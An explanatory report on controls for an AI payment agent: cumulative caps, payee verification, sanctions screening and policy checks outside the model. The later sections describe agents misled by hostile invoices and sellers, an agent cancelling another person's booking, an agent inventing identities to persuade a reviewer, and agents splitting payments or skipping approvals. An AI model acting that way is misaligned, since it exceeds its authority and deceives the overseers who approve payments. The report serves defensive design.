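A cumulative limit caps the total of unattended payments over a period. The €100 running total in Europe's low-value authentication exemption is a small example. For each payment the agent proposes, a program outside the model should do the following:

1. Add up the unattended payments to that payee in the past 24 hours, including any that the program has released but the bank has not confirmed.
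2. Do the same for all linked payees together, such as suppliers that share a bank account, tax number or owner.
3. Do the same for all the agent's payments.
4. Add the proposed amount to each total, and hold the payment if any total would exceed its cap.
5. Otherwise, record the payment in every total and release it.

The program holds a payment if the existing total plus the proposed amount exceeds any of the caps.

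With a daily cap of $25,000 per payee, the program sends the first two $12,000 payments, which total $24,000. It holds the other 38 of the forty payments, because a third would bring the total to $36,000. The cap extends the directors' $25,000 ceiling from a single payment to a day's payments to one payee.

When a payment exceeds the cap, the earlier payments that counted toward it may also be wrong. The reviewer should check those too, while the bank may still be able to recall them.

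The window should cover the 24 hours before each proposal, not a calendar day. If the total reset at midnight, the agent could send $24,000 at 23:55 and another $24,000 at 00:05. Even with a rolling window, a fraudster could collect $24,000 a day, or $480,000 over 20 days, so Larkmoor also needs a cap over a longer period.

| What the cap covers | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| One payee and any linked payees | 24 hours | $25,000 |
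| One payee and any linked payees | 30 days | 1.5 times their highest month in the past year |
| All unattended payments | 1 hour | $120,000 |
| All unattended payments | 24 hours | $600,000 |

If a supplier's highest month was $20,000, its 30-day cap is $30,000, and the patient fraudster gets $24,000 before the program holds a payment.

The hourly cap of $120,000 limits how fast the agent can send money. Larkmoor's unattended payments average about $55,000 an hour over an eight-hour day, so the cap leaves room for normal variation. If the agent tried to send $12,000 to each of forty suppliers at once, at most ten payments would go out in the first hour. The rest could follow over the next few hours if nobody reacted, so the first held payment should alert someone who can stop the agent.

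Spending caps can also miss commitments. Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy, argues that ten purchases, each permitted on its own, may leave a firm dependent on one supplier or bound by overlapping contracts. A subscription at $900 a month with a 36-month minimum term commits Larkmoor to $32,400, though each payment looks trivial. The program should count the full commitment when the agent signs up, much as the British Treasury counts the whole-life cost of a project.

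### Simultaneous requests and shared budgets

The calculation can fail when the agent proposes two payments at once. Suppose a supplier has already received $12,000 today and the agent proposes two more payments of $12,000 each. If the program checks both before recording either, each check gives a total of $24,000. Both payments then go out, bringing the actual total to $36,000.

To prevent this, the program must check the total and reserve the amount in a single step that no other request can interrupt. When it then checks the second request, $24,000 is already counted, so it holds that request. The European Union's Instant Payments Regulation similarly requires the payer's bank to verify that the money is available and reserve or debit it before sending an instant transfer. If the payee's bank does not confirm receipt within 10 seconds, the payer's bank must restore the account. Larkmoor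 should release a reservation only when the bank confirms that the payment failed, since the money may have moved even if no reply arrives.

Using several agents creates the same problem on a larger scale. If Larkmoor runs five agents and gives each its own $25,000 cap per payee, one supplier could receive $120,000 in a day through two $12,000 payments from each. The caps should therefore apply to Larkmoor as a whole, including its entities in Singapore, Germany and the United States, with one shared record of the totals.

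If the shared record becomes unavailable, the agents should hold their payments. Larkmoor could instead divide the $600,000 daily total in advance, for example by giving each of the five agents $120,000. The agents could then stay within the total without checking a shared record, but one might use up its share while another had plenty left. The per-payee caps would still need a shared record unless each supplier was assigned to only one agent.

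### New payees and changed bank details

A first payment to a new payee should need sign-off whatever its size. So should the first payment after a payee's bank details change.

The main reason is invoice fraud. In an invoice or mandate scam, a criminal persuades the victim to redirect a genuine payment to an account the criminal controls, often by posing as a supplier whose bank details have changed. The *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, records 1,217 such cases on business accounts in 2025, with losses of £28.0 million over 2,092 payments. That is about £13,400 a payment and £23,000 a case. Victims got back £10.6 million, or 38%, so the unrecovered share was 0.62, compared with Larkmoor's average of 0.4.

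American losses are much larger. In 2025 the FBI received 24,768 complaints of business email compromise, in which criminals use hacked or imitated email accounts to obtain payments. Reported losses came to $3.05 billion, or about $123,000 a complaint. The two averages are not directly comparable, because the American figures are based on victims' complaints, cover more kinds of fraud and include some house buyers.

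A $12,500 limit would catch many of these payments, since £13,400 is about $17,400 at $1.30 to the pound. But a criminal can send a smaller invoice, and the eventual loss can exceed the first payment. Once the agent has accepted a false account number, it will pay every later invoice from that supplier into the same account until someone notices.

Suppose Larkmoor would send $12,000 to a false account before the real supplier complained, a phone call to the supplier catches 90% of fraudulent changes to bank details, and each call costs $15 in staff time. If 62% of stolen money is never recovered, calling to check a fraudulent change prevents an expected loss of about $6,700. Larkmoor can't know the fraud rate in advance, but the calls save more than they cost if more than one change in 450 is fraudulent.

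The reviewer should call a number from the original contract, not one from the invoice or the email announcing the change. UK Finance notes that criminals often intercept emails or take over an email account, so a reply asking for confirmation may go to the criminal. The agent should be able to propose changes to a supplier's record but not make them, because otherwise it could treat a new account as an existing one.

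This rule also addresses the weakness of the per-payee cap, because a fraudster who wants to spread $600,000 over 50 new accounts must first get a person to approve each account. The rule would do little against a criminal who has taken over a real supplier's bank account, or an employee who approves false suppliers, so Larkmoor still needs the caps.

### What the European name check catches

Since 9 October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to offer verification of payee, a free check that the payee's name on a euro transfer matches the account number. Banks in EU countries outside the euro area have until 9 July 2027. The payer's bank must run the check before the payer can authorise the transfer. If the name almost matches, the bank shows the payer the name on the account. If it doesn't match, the bank warns that the money may go to someone else.

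This is useful against a criminal who puts a real supplier's name next to a different account number, but it has several gaps.

**The payer can ignore the warning.** Under the regulation, banks must let a payer authorise a transfer even if the check finds a difference. If only the agent receives the result, it may decide that the difference is a spelling mistake and proceed. Larkmoor's fixed program should therefore receive the result and hold the payment itself. Ignoring a warning may also weaken Larkmoor's claim to a refund, but if a bank fails to perform the check and the payment goes to the wrong account as a result, the bank must refund it.

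**Companies can turn the check off for files of payments.** This opt-out suits firms that pay thousands of employees at once, but it would remove the check from many of an agent's payments. It applies only to files with more than one transaction, according to a presentation for corporate clients by the German bank DZ Bank (2025). Larkmoor's German entity should keep the check on.

**An inconclusive result may not stop the payment.** The payments company Convera has checked euro payments in uploaded files since 15 June 2026, according to its *Verification of Payee (VoP)*. A payment proceeds automatically after a match, a close match or a result of "verification not possible". Larkmoor should hold payments that return either of the last two results, at least for accounts it has not paid before.

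**A fraudulent account can pass the name check.** A criminal can register a company with a name close to a supplier's, open an account for it and put the name and account number on an invoice. If the agent copies these details from the invoice, the bank will report a match. Larkmoor should send the bank the name from its own supplier record instead. Even then, the check only shows who holds the account, not whether Larkmoor owes them money.

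**Most of the world is outside the scheme.** The European Payments Council, which sets the scheme's rules, lists 2,768 participating payment providers, only 25 of them outside the euro area (EPC, 2026). The next version of the rules, planned for November 2027, may extend the check to other currencies in the European Economic Area and to some neighbouring countries, but it would still not cover a supplier in the United States.

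False alarms are another problem. Natixis' *Verification of Payee* cites first-month figures from a system used by most French banks: 80% of 180 million transactions produced a match or partial match. If the 20% that produced neither is typical, holding all such payments would overwhelm Larkmoor's reviewers. Many of those results may reflect trading names or incomplete records, so Larkmoor should ask suppliers for the exact name on their account before enforcing the rule.

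The EU's coming Payment Services Regulation will extend the name check to all credit transfers, according to Linklaters' *PSD3 breakthrough EU legislators agree payments regulation reforms*. According to Arthur Cox's *PSD3 and PSR final compromise texts published*, the name-check provisions will apply 27 months after the regulation enters into force, six months later than most of the regulation. On the current timetable, that will be mid-2029.

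### Month-end and other peaks

The usual objection to caps is that they stop legitimate payments when a firm is busiest. Suppose Larkmoor has $1.2 million of small invoices due on the last working day of the month. The $600,000 daily cap would hold half of them, leaving about 630 payments for reviewers who normally sign off 200 a month. The reviewers would either pay suppliers late or approve payments without reading them. After a few such days, someone would probably raise the cap permanently.

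This is a good argument against a flat cap, but Larkmoor can plan for most peaks. The finance director could approve a cap of $1.4 million for the last working day of each month, with a higher hourly cap to match, and have both expire that evening. The exception should cover only payees that Larkmoor has already verified, and the per-payee caps should stay the same, because fraudsters also know when month-end is. Larkmoor can also reduce the peak by letting the agent pay some invoices a few days early.

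For ordinary days, Larkmoor can set the cap from its own records. It could take the daily totals for the past year, leave out month-end and any known fraud, and choose an amount that only about 1% of the remaining days exceeded. The cap would then interrupt normal work two or three times a year. A person should approve each increase, because a cap that automatically followed recent payments would rise as a slow fraud grew. If fraudulent payments pushed the cap up by 10% a month, it would double in just over seven months.

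Holding a payment also does much less damage than refusing it. At 5% annual interest, a one-day delay to $600,000 of payments costs about $82. A manager can compare the held total with the list of invoices due, look closely at anything unusual and approve a higher cap for that day, without signing off all 630 payments. The program should tell the agent that the payments are waiting for a person's approval, so the agent doesn't treat them as failed and look for another way to send the money.

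A bank's cap may be less flexible. Under the Instant Payments Regulation, a customer can ask its bank to set a daily or per-transaction limit on instant transfers. If a payment would exceed the limit, the bank must refuse it and tell the customer how to change the limit. Larkmoor's German entity should therefore set its daily limit at the bank somewhat above its highest planned daily total, so that the bank refuses a payment only if Larkmoor's program has failed.

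## Payments that cross a jurisdiction

The limits and caps described so far are all based on amounts of money. A $500 payment can pass all of them and still breach sanctions, and Larkmoor may never get the money back if it reaches the wrong account abroad. The simplest response is to have a person approve every cross-jurisdiction payment. At Larkmoor, that would add 2,450 sign-offs a month, mostly for payments of about $500, so it matters which payments the rule covers and how much loss it would prevent.

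### Which payments count

To decide whether a payment crosses a jurisdiction, Larkmoor's program needs a country for each of the following:

1. The payer, meaning the Larkmoor entity that owes the money, not the group as a whole.
2. The payee, meaning the company named in the contract.
3. The payer's bank, at the branch that holds the account.
4. The payee's bank, at the branch that holds the account.
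5. The route, meaning every bank and payment system between those two banks.

If more than one country appears, the payment crosses a jurisdiction. If the program can't fill in an entry, it should assume that the payment crosses a jurisdiction.

Currency is the best clue to a payment's route, although it is not on the list. Banks outside the United States usually settle dollar payments through banks in New York. The program should therefore assume that a dollar payment passes through the United States unless the bank confirms another route, such as Hong Kong's local clearing system for dollars.

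A payee's ownership also doesn't determine whether a payment crosses a jurisdiction. A company in Munich with a Brazilian parent is still a German company. But a payment can be illegal because of who owns the payee, so the program should record each payee's owners and check the owners separately.

Some payments are hard to classify. A €900 transfer from Larkmoor's German entity to a French supplier crosses a jurisdiction, because French law governs the payee and its bank. But it is also about the safest foreign payment Larkmoor makes, since it needs no currency conversion and the same EU sanctions bind both banks.

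If the Singapore entity pays a supplier in Thailand $8,000, the payment also involves the United States, because the dollars move through New York. The same would be true if the supplier were in Singapore and both firms banked there, although a clerk would probably call that payment domestic. A foreign firm that causes a New York bank to breach US sanctions can itself be liable. In 2017, the Singapore company CSE TransTel agreed to pay about $12 million to settle such a case with the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the US Treasury office that enforces sanctions. It had used dollars from an account in Singapore to pay suppliers for work on projects in Iran.

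A transfer from Larkmoor's US entity to its German one also crosses a jurisdiction, since the two are separate legal persons. If the agent sends the wrong amount, the money stays in the group, so the unrecovered share might be only 0.05. Even with an error rate of 1%, human sign-off would save more than it costs only on transfers above $20,000. That threshold holds only if the program takes the account number from a fixed list of group accounts. Otherwise, a criminal posing as the group treasurer could supply a different account number.

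The last case is a payment within Germany. The German entity owes €700 to a laboratory in Munich, and a sanctioned businessman owns 60% of the laboratory. Both parties, both banks and the route are German, but the payment would normally be illegal, because EU asset freezes also forbid making money available to a listed person indirectly. A rule based on borders would miss it, so Larkmoor has to screen all 10,000 of its monthly payments for sanctions, not just the 2,500 that cross a border.

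### Sanctions have no minimum amount

Sanctions screening means checking the parties to a payment against lists of persons and countries that the law prohibits dealing with. OFAC warns in its *Sanctions Compliance Guidance for Instant Payment Systems* (2022) that a payment of any amount could breach its regulations.

Even a small transaction can breach sanctions. The UK's Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI), the British counterpart of OFAC, describes a £250 cash withdrawal from a business account at Wise, a UK payments firm, in its *Report Concerning Breach of Financial Sanctions Regulations* (2023). A person the government had just sanctioned owned or controlled the company that held the account.

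| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Wednesday 29 June 2022, 11:05 | OFSI adds the person to its list |
| Thursday, 00:59 | Wise's data supplier updates its own list |
| Thursday, 04:20 | Wise's software raises an alert and stops transfers, but leaves the debit card working |
| Thursday, 07:25 | An employee of the company withdraws £250 with the card |
| Friday, 05:24 | A member of Wise's staff finds a likely match and refers it to specialists, who do not work weekends |
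| Monday 4 July, 11:02 | Wise blocks the card |

OFSI did not fine Wise, which had reported the breach itself, but judged the case moderately severe and published it.

Larkmoor's program could fail in the same ways. It might use a sanctions list that is 14 hours old, or block a bank transfer while the agent can still pay by card. A payment can also pass screening on Friday, wait for sign-off over the weekend and go to a company that a government sanctioned on Saturday, so the program should screen each payment again just before release. OFSI expects firms to review alerts at weekends if they do business then, so a firm whose agent pays on Sundays may need staff that day. Larkmoor can avoid most of this weekend work by holding every flagged payment until Monday.

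OFSI can fine a firm for breaching sanctions without showing that the firm knew, or had reasonable cause to suspect, that it was doing so (*Financial sanctions enforcement and monetary penalties guidance*, 2026). The maximum fine is £1 million or half the value of the funds, whichever is greater. OFSI can also fine a director or manager whose neglect led to the breach. *New and updated enforcement framework* (Thomson, 2026) sets out a plan to raise the maximum to £2 million or the full value of the breach, which requires legislation. Larkmoor has no British entity, but it would need to consider British sanctions if, for example, it paid through a bank in London.

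### How penalties relate to the amount

The maximum civil penalty under the main US sanctions statute is $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, according to OFAC's enforcement guidelines in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. The $377,700 figure is from 2025 and still applies because a government shutdown prevented the publication of the price data needed for the 2026 adjustment, as Baker McKenzie's *US inflation adjustment for federal civil monetary penalties nixed for 2026* (2026) explains.

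Most penalties start well below the statutory maximum. If a firm discloses an ordinary breach before anyone else discovers it, the starting penalty is half the value of the transaction. For other ordinary breaches, OFAC uses a schedule. Its *Appendix A to Part 501* (2017) sets the starting penalty at $1,000 for transactions below $1,000, and $10,000 for those from $1,000 to just under $10,000. An annotated copy, *Appendix A to Part 501*, lists $25,000 for transactions from $10,000 up to $25,000. For an egregious breach that the firm did not disclose, the starting penalty is the statutory maximum.

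| Payment to a sanctioned party | Ordinary breach, disclosed first | Ordinary breach, not disclosed | Egregious breach, not disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | $250 | $1,000 | $377,700 |
| $1,500 | $750 | $10,000 | $377,700 |
| $6,000 | $3,000 | $10,000 | $377,700 |
| $20,000 | $10,000 | $25,000 | $377,700 |

The penalty for an undisclosed ordinary sanctions breach is nearly seven times the payment for a $1,500 transfer, but 1.25 times for a $20,000 transfer. Small payments are therefore riskier per dollar, unless the firm finds the breach first and reports it. OFAC generally reduces the penalty by up to 25% for a first violation, and it can close a case with a warning letter or no action.

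For a small payment, the $300,000 penalty used earlier to show the limits of the break-even formula would imply an egregious breach. When OFAC decides whether a breach is egregious, it gives particular weight to whether the firm was wilful or reckless and to what the firm knew. It considers, among other things, whether a business process, even one with a legitimate purpose, made it difficult or impossible for the firm to know about the conduct, and letting an agent make payments unattended fits that description fairly well.

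The guidelines do not address payment agents, so it is hard to predict how OFAC would treat one. But OFAC does consider the quality of a firm's compliance programme under them. A firm that screened the payee and kept a record of the result should be better placed than one that asked its agent to "watch out for sanctions".

### What screening can and cannot catch

Screening software produces false alarms because many people share a name and because it accepts approximate matches to allow for different spellings. Suppose one in 100,000 of Larkmoor's payments would go to a sanctioned party, and the software flags 1% of all payments. Larkmoor would get 100 alerts a month but one true match every ten months, or about 1,000 alerts for each true match. The program can reduce the number of alerts by storing each cleared match until the payee's details or the list changes.

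OFAC encourages financial institutions to consider AI tools that reduce false positives. Larkmoor's agent could collect company records and ownership documents for the person who reviews an alert. It should not clear the alert itself, because some of what it reads may come from the payee.

The main weakness of name screening is that it can miss who owns a company. OFAC treats a company as sanctioned if sanctioned persons together own at least 50% of it, even if the company appears on no list. The invoice won't show this. Larkmoor needs ownership data when it first accepts a supplier and has to update it when the supplier's ownership changes. Without that data, a clerk who approves the laboratory's €700 invoice would probably miss the problem too.

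### Recall, currency and intermediary banks

Mistaken payments are harder to correct across a border even when they don't involve sanctions, and most don't. To recall a transfer, Larkmoor's bank has to ask the next bank in the chain, which may have to ask another. The payee's bank generally needs its customer's consent or a legal order before it returns money already in the account. If the payee refuses, a lawyer's first letter could cost more than a $500 payment, so Larkmoor would probably write the money off. The cross-border example below therefore assumes that 80% of a wrong payment is lost, twice the average used so far.

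Currency conversion creates errors that do not occur in domestic payments. Suppose a Singapore supplier bills Larkmoor "$12,000", meaning Singapore dollars, and the agent sends US dollars. At US$0.78 to the Singapore dollar, Larkmoor owed US$9,360 and has overpaid by US$2,640. The value limit would not catch this, because both amounts are below US$12,500. The program should take the currency from the purchase order and convert every amount into US dollars at its own rate before it applies any limit.

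Davidovic and Tourpe point out that waiting for human approval may increase liquidity risk and make hedges less effective. If Larkmoor has bought euros for delivery on Friday and the reviewer approves the payment on Monday, the euros sit idle over the weekend. If it hasn't bought them yet, they may cost more by then. The reviewer should approve both the amount the supplier will receive and the most that Larkmoor will pay for it, so that a small change in the exchange rate doesn't require a second approval.

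Each intermediary bank applies its own country's law and may hold the payment while it investigates, which makes the agent more likely to pay twice. An intermediary may also deduct a fee, so that a supplier who billed $900 receives $875 and sends a reminder. The agent needs to recognise that Larkmoor owes at most $25, not another $900.

Davidovic and Tourpe expect agents to choose between correspondent banks, local partners and other payment routes as costs and conditions change. This could save Larkmoor money, but a route that was entirely European on Monday might pass through New York on Tuesday. If the agent changes the route after sign-off and the new one adds a country, the approval should lapse.

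### Capital controls and conflicting duties

Some countries restrict how much money may leave or require documents first. Chinese rules, for example, require a tax filing before a company pays more than $50,000 abroad for services. Because such controls mainly bind the sender, the direction of a payment matters as well as the two countries involved. Singapore, Germany and the United States have no comparable general restrictions, but the controls would matter if Larkmoor opened a subsidiary in China. The program should hold a payment until any required filing is complete.

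Two jurisdictions can also impose contradictory duties. The EU's blocking statute, Regulation 2271/96, forbids EU companies to comply with certain US sanctions on Cuba and Iran. If Larkmoor's German entity makes a payment that EU law permits but those US sanctions forbid, a US intermediary may have to block it and report it to OFAC within ten business days. The German entity may have to inform the European Commission within 30 days. An agent told to obey every country's sanctions could put the German entity in breach of EU law by refusing the payment, so a lawyer should make the decision, whatever the amount.

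### The amounts that trigger data and reporting duties

Rules on international payments contain many amounts that look like ready-made approval limits. The best known come from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards. Its Recommendation 16 covers the information that must accompany a payment so that banks and investigators can identify the sender and recipient.

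FATF revised its travel rule in June 2025. The standard information for cross-border payments of more than 1,000 dollars or euros between individuals is name, address and date of birth (FATF, 2025). Countries may require less information for payments below a threshold they choose, up to 1,000, according to CGAP's *FATF's Revised Travel Rule*. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) notes that the minimum information for smaller payments has not changed. For purchases by credit, debit or prepaid card, the card number should accompany the payment whatever the amount.

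These standards take effect through national law, and countries have until the end of 2030 to prepare, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FATF consults on guidance to increase payment transparency* (2026). In June 2026, FATF (2026) invited comments on guidance for implementing them. The revision also introduces alignment checks to detect misdirected payments. These could eventually give Larkmoor something like the European name check in more countries.

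In the meantime, each country has its own figures.

| Rule | Amount | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2023/1113 | Above €1,000, for transfers leaving the EU | The payer's bank sends fuller details of the payer, such as an address, as well as names and account numbers |
| US travel rule | $3,000 or more | The bank passes on details of the payer and the payment |
| Singapore rules for banks | Above S$1,500, for cross-border transfers | The bank sends fuller details of the payer |
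| German external payments report | Above €50,000 | The company itself reports the payment to the Bundesbank, though payments for imported goods are exempt |
| US currency transaction report | Above $10,000 in cash | The bank reports the cash; ordinary transfers do not count |

None of these rules requires a person to approve the payment. They determine what information a bank needs or what is reported to an authority afterwards, and software can supply the information and make the reports. The amounts reflect a compromise between the cost of collecting data and its use to investigators, and are unrelated to how often Larkmoor's agent makes mistakes.

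The revised FATF standard affects how Larkmoor designs its program. Under the standard, the payment chain starts with the financial institution that receives the customer's instruction. Larkmoor's agent acts before that point, so the bank can only pass on what the agent gives it. If the address field is empty, the agent might invent a plausible address to get the payment through. The program should fill the field from the supplier record and hold the payment if the record has no address.

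The agent also must not split a payment to stay below one of these amounts. Under the EU regulation, banks add linked transfers together when they apply the €1,000 threshold. A series of €950 payments on one invoice could also look like an attempt to avoid detection, even if the agent split the invoice only to save time.

### Ten seconds for an instant payment

An instant euro transfer leaves no time for a person to intervene. Under the EU's Instant Payments Regulation, the payee must have the money within ten seconds of the payer's bank receiving the order, at any hour of any day. A reviewer who got an alert at the moment of sending would barely have time to open it. Sign-off must therefore come before Larkmoor submits the payment:

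1. The program identifies the countries involved, screens the parties and checks the amount.
2. If the payment needs sign-off, the program holds it before the bank receives anything.
3. A person approves the exact payee, account, amount, currency and route.
4. The program screens the parties again and confirms that nothing has changed.
5. The program submits the payment.

Larkmoor also can't rely on its bank to catch a sanctioned payee during those ten seconds. For EU asset freezes, the regulation requires each bank to check its own customers at least once a day instead of screening the parties to every instant transfer. This should work well as long as the payee's bank keeps accurate records, but Larkmoor can't verify them.

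OFAC generally considers purely domestic US payment systems less risky than those that allow cross-border payments. It encourages instant payment systems to let a bank take a suspicious payment out of automatic processing while it investigates. Even if a system allows this, the bank will use the pause to investigate sanctions concerns, not to check whether Larkmoor owes the supplier $6,000.

Larkmoor should review international transfers before the agent sends them, even though slower ones may take a day or more. The agent may not know which route the bank will use, and a request to cancel depends on every bank in the chain acting quickly.

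### Does every cross-border payment need sign-off?

A rule requiring sign-off on every cross-border payment would cost Larkmoor $14,700 a month for 2,450 extra reviews. Suppose the error rate is 0.2% for domestic payments and five times as high for cross-border ones, so p is 1%. If 80% of each wrong payment is lost and reviewers still catch 60% of errors, the rule would prevent about $11,160 in losses.

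| Size of payment | Extra sign-offs | Review cost | Loss prevented | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $2,000 | 2,250 | $13,500 | $5,400 | −$8,100 |
| $2,000 to $12,500 | 200 | $1,200 | $5,760 | +$4,560 |
| Total | 2,450 | $14,700 | $11,160 | −$3,540 |

The rule works well for the middle band and badly for the small payments. The break-even formula gives a better dividing line:

A* = $6 / (0.01 × 0.8 × 0.6) = $1,250

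Suppose 150 of the small payments are above $1,250, with an average of $1,550. A separate cross-border limit of $1,250 would then add 350 sign-offs a month instead of 2,450. They would cost $2,100 and prevent $6,876 in losses, for a net gain of $4,776. Larkmoor would be $8,316 a month better off than under the blanket rule. The $1,250 limit is close to FATF's threshold of 1,000 only by coincidence.

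This calculation leaves out sanctions penalties, which do not shrink in proportion to the payment. The blanket rule would cover another 2,100 payments below $1,250. To justify the extra cost, reviewers would have to prevent $8,316 a month in expected penalties, or about $4 per payment. If they caught 60% of sanctioned payees and every breach led to the $377,700 maximum, the rule would break even if one in 57,000 of these payments went to a sanctioned party. That risk is plausible for a firm that trades in difficult markets. But if the typical penalty were $1,000, one in 150 would have to go to a sanctioned party for the rule to break even.

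Reviewers would probably catch far fewer than the assumed 60%. Software has already compared the names with the lists, so the remaining cases mostly involve hidden owners, which a reviewer with only an invoice would rarely notice. If reviewers caught 5% of these cases, the rule would break even only if at least one payment in about 4,800 were prohibited, even at the maximum penalty. Better ownership data would help more, and it would also cover the 7,350 unattended domestic payments that the blanket rule leaves out.

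A more convincing argument for the blanket rule is that Larkmoor doesn't know the cross-border error rate when it starts. If a quarter of the 1,500 clean payments from its parallel run crossed a border, they support an error rate below 0.8% for cross-border payments as a group. But errors can cluster by invoice layout, so this figure may be a poor guide to the error rate for a particular country.

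Human sign-off on a $500 cross-border payment is worthwhile if more than 2.5% of such payments are wrong. By the rule of three, 120 payments without an error would rule out a rate that high. Larkmoor makes about 107 small cross-border payments each working day, so the group as a whole would reach 120 in just over a day. A country pair with five payments a month would take two years.

Larkmoor should therefore use the blanket rule for its first month and keep it for country pairs with little history. It could pool the histories of pairs that use the same invoice formats, currency and bank route. After the first month, using the blanket rule for the other pairs would take too much time from the people who also review the $120,000 payments.

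### Who approves which payment

OFAC regards a payment as less risky if it matches a customer's previously vetted behaviour, and as riskier if the amount is much larger than usual or the payee is a foreign person the customer hasn't dealt with before. Its guidance is for financial institutions, but Larkmoor can use the same factors. It can grade each country pair, in each direction, as follows:

- **Grade A:** both countries apply the same sanctions and use the same currency, and the route involves no other country. Germany to France in euros is an example.
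- **Grade B:** other pairs with no special legal restrictions and at least 300 clean payments, which support an error rate of no more than 1%. Singapore to Thailand in dollars could qualify.
- **Grade C:** pairs with capital controls, conflicting laws, extensive sanctions or fewer than 300 clean payments.

If a pair is in grade C for a legal reason, a clean payment record should not move it out. If the law forbids nearly all dealings with a country, as US law does with North Korea, the program should refuse the payment unless a compliance officer confirms that a licence or exemption applies.

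For grade A, the table assumes an error rate of 0.4% and an unrecovered share of 0.5, which gives a limit of $5,000. Grade B uses the $1,250 limit. A second reviewer is worth paying for above $15,000 in grade A and above $3,750 in grade B, by the same calculation as for domestic payments. The caps on totals and the phone call to check new bank details still apply.

| Screening result and payee history | Domestic | Grade A | Grade B | Grade C |
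|---|---|---|---|---|
| No match, payee already verified and paid | Agent up to $12,500; one reviewer up to $37,500; two above that | Agent up to $5,000; one reviewer up to $15,000; two above that | Agent up to $1,250; one reviewer up to $3,750; two above that | One reviewer up to $1,250; two above that |
| No match, new payee or new bank details | One reviewer up to $37,500; two above that | One reviewer up to $15,000; two above that | One reviewer up to $3,750; two above that | One reviewer and the compliance officer |
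| Possible match, or owners unknown | Compliance officer first, then one or two reviewers, depending on the amount | Same as domestic | Same as domestic | Compliance officer first, then two reviewers |
| Confirmed match | Nobody may approve; the compliance officer decides what to freeze and report | Same as domestic | Same as domestic | Same as domestic |

If the suppliers are already verified, the agent can pay the French supplier €900 without human approval, while the $8,000 payment to Thailand needs two reviewers. The €700 payment to the Munich laboratory goes to the compliance officer, who will refuse it once the ownership records confirm the match.

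## Enforcing the limits outside the model

The easiest way to apply these rules would be to write them into the agent's instructions. Larkmoor could tell its agent never to pay more than $12,500 without approval, add the table of who approves what, and give it the bank login. This would probably work on most days.

A language model has no separate mechanism that blocks a payment of $12,501. An instruction makes some outputs more likely than others, but everything else the model reads, including the invoices, can weaken its effect. In Rupawalla's Bank-World tests, about one in six of the payments that agents made on tasks requiring approval had no matching approval.

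If Larkmoor's agent did far better and ignored the limit for one in 1,000 of the payments above it, 200 such payments a month would mean an average of one lapse every five months. Sign-off on a $120,000 payment prevents $57.60 of expected loss, so random lapses would cost about $12 a month. The lapses are unlikely to be random, though, because an invoice that gets the agent to ignore its limit is probably also false. The agent would then skip approval on the payments that most need it.

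A policy check, the fixed program outside the model, compares a few fields with a few rules. It doesn't process the invoice's prose, so persuasive wording there cannot override the rules. *Faramesh* (2026), a design for such a program, requires every action to pass through it. For Larkmoor, this means the program holds the bank credentials and the agent has none. *Faramesh* also converts each action to a standard form before checking it, so that "USD 12,500" and "$12,500.00" get the same result.

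An agent can also break an unenforced rule without being attacked. SC Media's *The API was built for applications* describes a man in Melbourne who asked his AI assistant to move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, so the agent cancelled the spot of the person ahead of him and could not undo it.

### Agents misled by outside text

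Researchers have tested whether hostile sellers and documents can mislead agents that spend money, with mixed results. In Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market that Microsoft researchers published in 2025, some attacks led some models to send all their payments to malicious sellers. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attack tried.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 did poorly against dishonest sellers in Agent Money Benchmark, which shows that newer models are not always safer. A patient attacker may need only a low success rate. If 1% of hostile invoices work and each attempt is independent, an attacker who sends 69 has an even chance of at least one success. Larkmoor should therefore assume that its agent will sometimes propose what an attacker wants.

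Agents may also overstep their authority on their own. According to SC Media, the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions across 122 evaluation runs with agents built on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. In the most serious case, an agent wrote malicious code and invented online identities to persuade a human reviewer to approve it. These were stress tests, so the figures don't predict how often an agent would misbehave when handling ordinary invoices.

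### Three layers

Davidovic and Tourpe propose dividing the payment process into three layers. In the first, the agent interprets a goal and turns it into a structured proposal. In the second, fixed rules determine whether the proposal may go ahead. In the third, the payment system settles it. For the filter housings, the agent would conclude in the first layer that Larkmoor owes $5,750, the second layer would check the payee and the limits, and the third would move the money. Davidovic and Tourpe offer the model as a design principle, and not all existing systems follow it.

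The program applies the second layer's rules the same way every time, but people choose the $12,500 figure and can change it. A fraud-detection model may also supply a risk score, and a rule determines how that score affects the payment. Larkmoor should use such scores only to make the outcome stricter, for example by holding a payment that the other rules would release.

In this design, a proposal that fails the second layer is either rejected or returned to the agent for revision. Revision is useful if the invoice number is missing, but risky if the amount is too high. An agent that learns $12,600 is over the limit may resubmit the payment as $12,400 or split it in two. Larkmoor's program should lock the invoice whenever it holds a payment for approval, and return a proposal only for faults that the agent can legitimately correct.

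### Singapore's framework for checks at runtime

Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR) describes the second layer in more detail. The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, published it with banks and technology companies on 3 July 2026. Baker McKenzie notes that SAFR is not regulatory guidance.

Under SAFR, each proposed action comes with a governance envelope, a structured record of what the agent intends to do, why, and on what evidence. Four components then handle it, as Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* explains:

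- Agent identity matches the action to a registered agent before any other check.
- The controls repository contains the institution's rules, drawn from its policies, regulations, product rules and users' mandates.
- The disposition engine compares the action with those rules and chooses one of four outcomes.
- The audit log records every decision in a form that nobody can alter without leaving evidence.

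| Outcome | What happens | Example at Larkmoor |
|---|---|---|
| Deny | The action does not go ahead | The payee is on a sanctions list |
| Escalate | A person reviews it first | The payment is above the value limit |
| Auto-execute | It goes ahead | A routine invoice from a known supplier |
| Observe | It goes ahead, with a flag for monitoring | A small invoice, but three times the supplier's usual amount |

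*SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* (Boksic, 2026) lists five factors that the disposition engine weighs: reversibility, financial materiality, the severity of the effect on customers, regulatory sensitivity, and novelty or anomaly. A value limit directly measures only financial materiality. Larkmoor's rules for new payees and foreign countries cover much of the rest.

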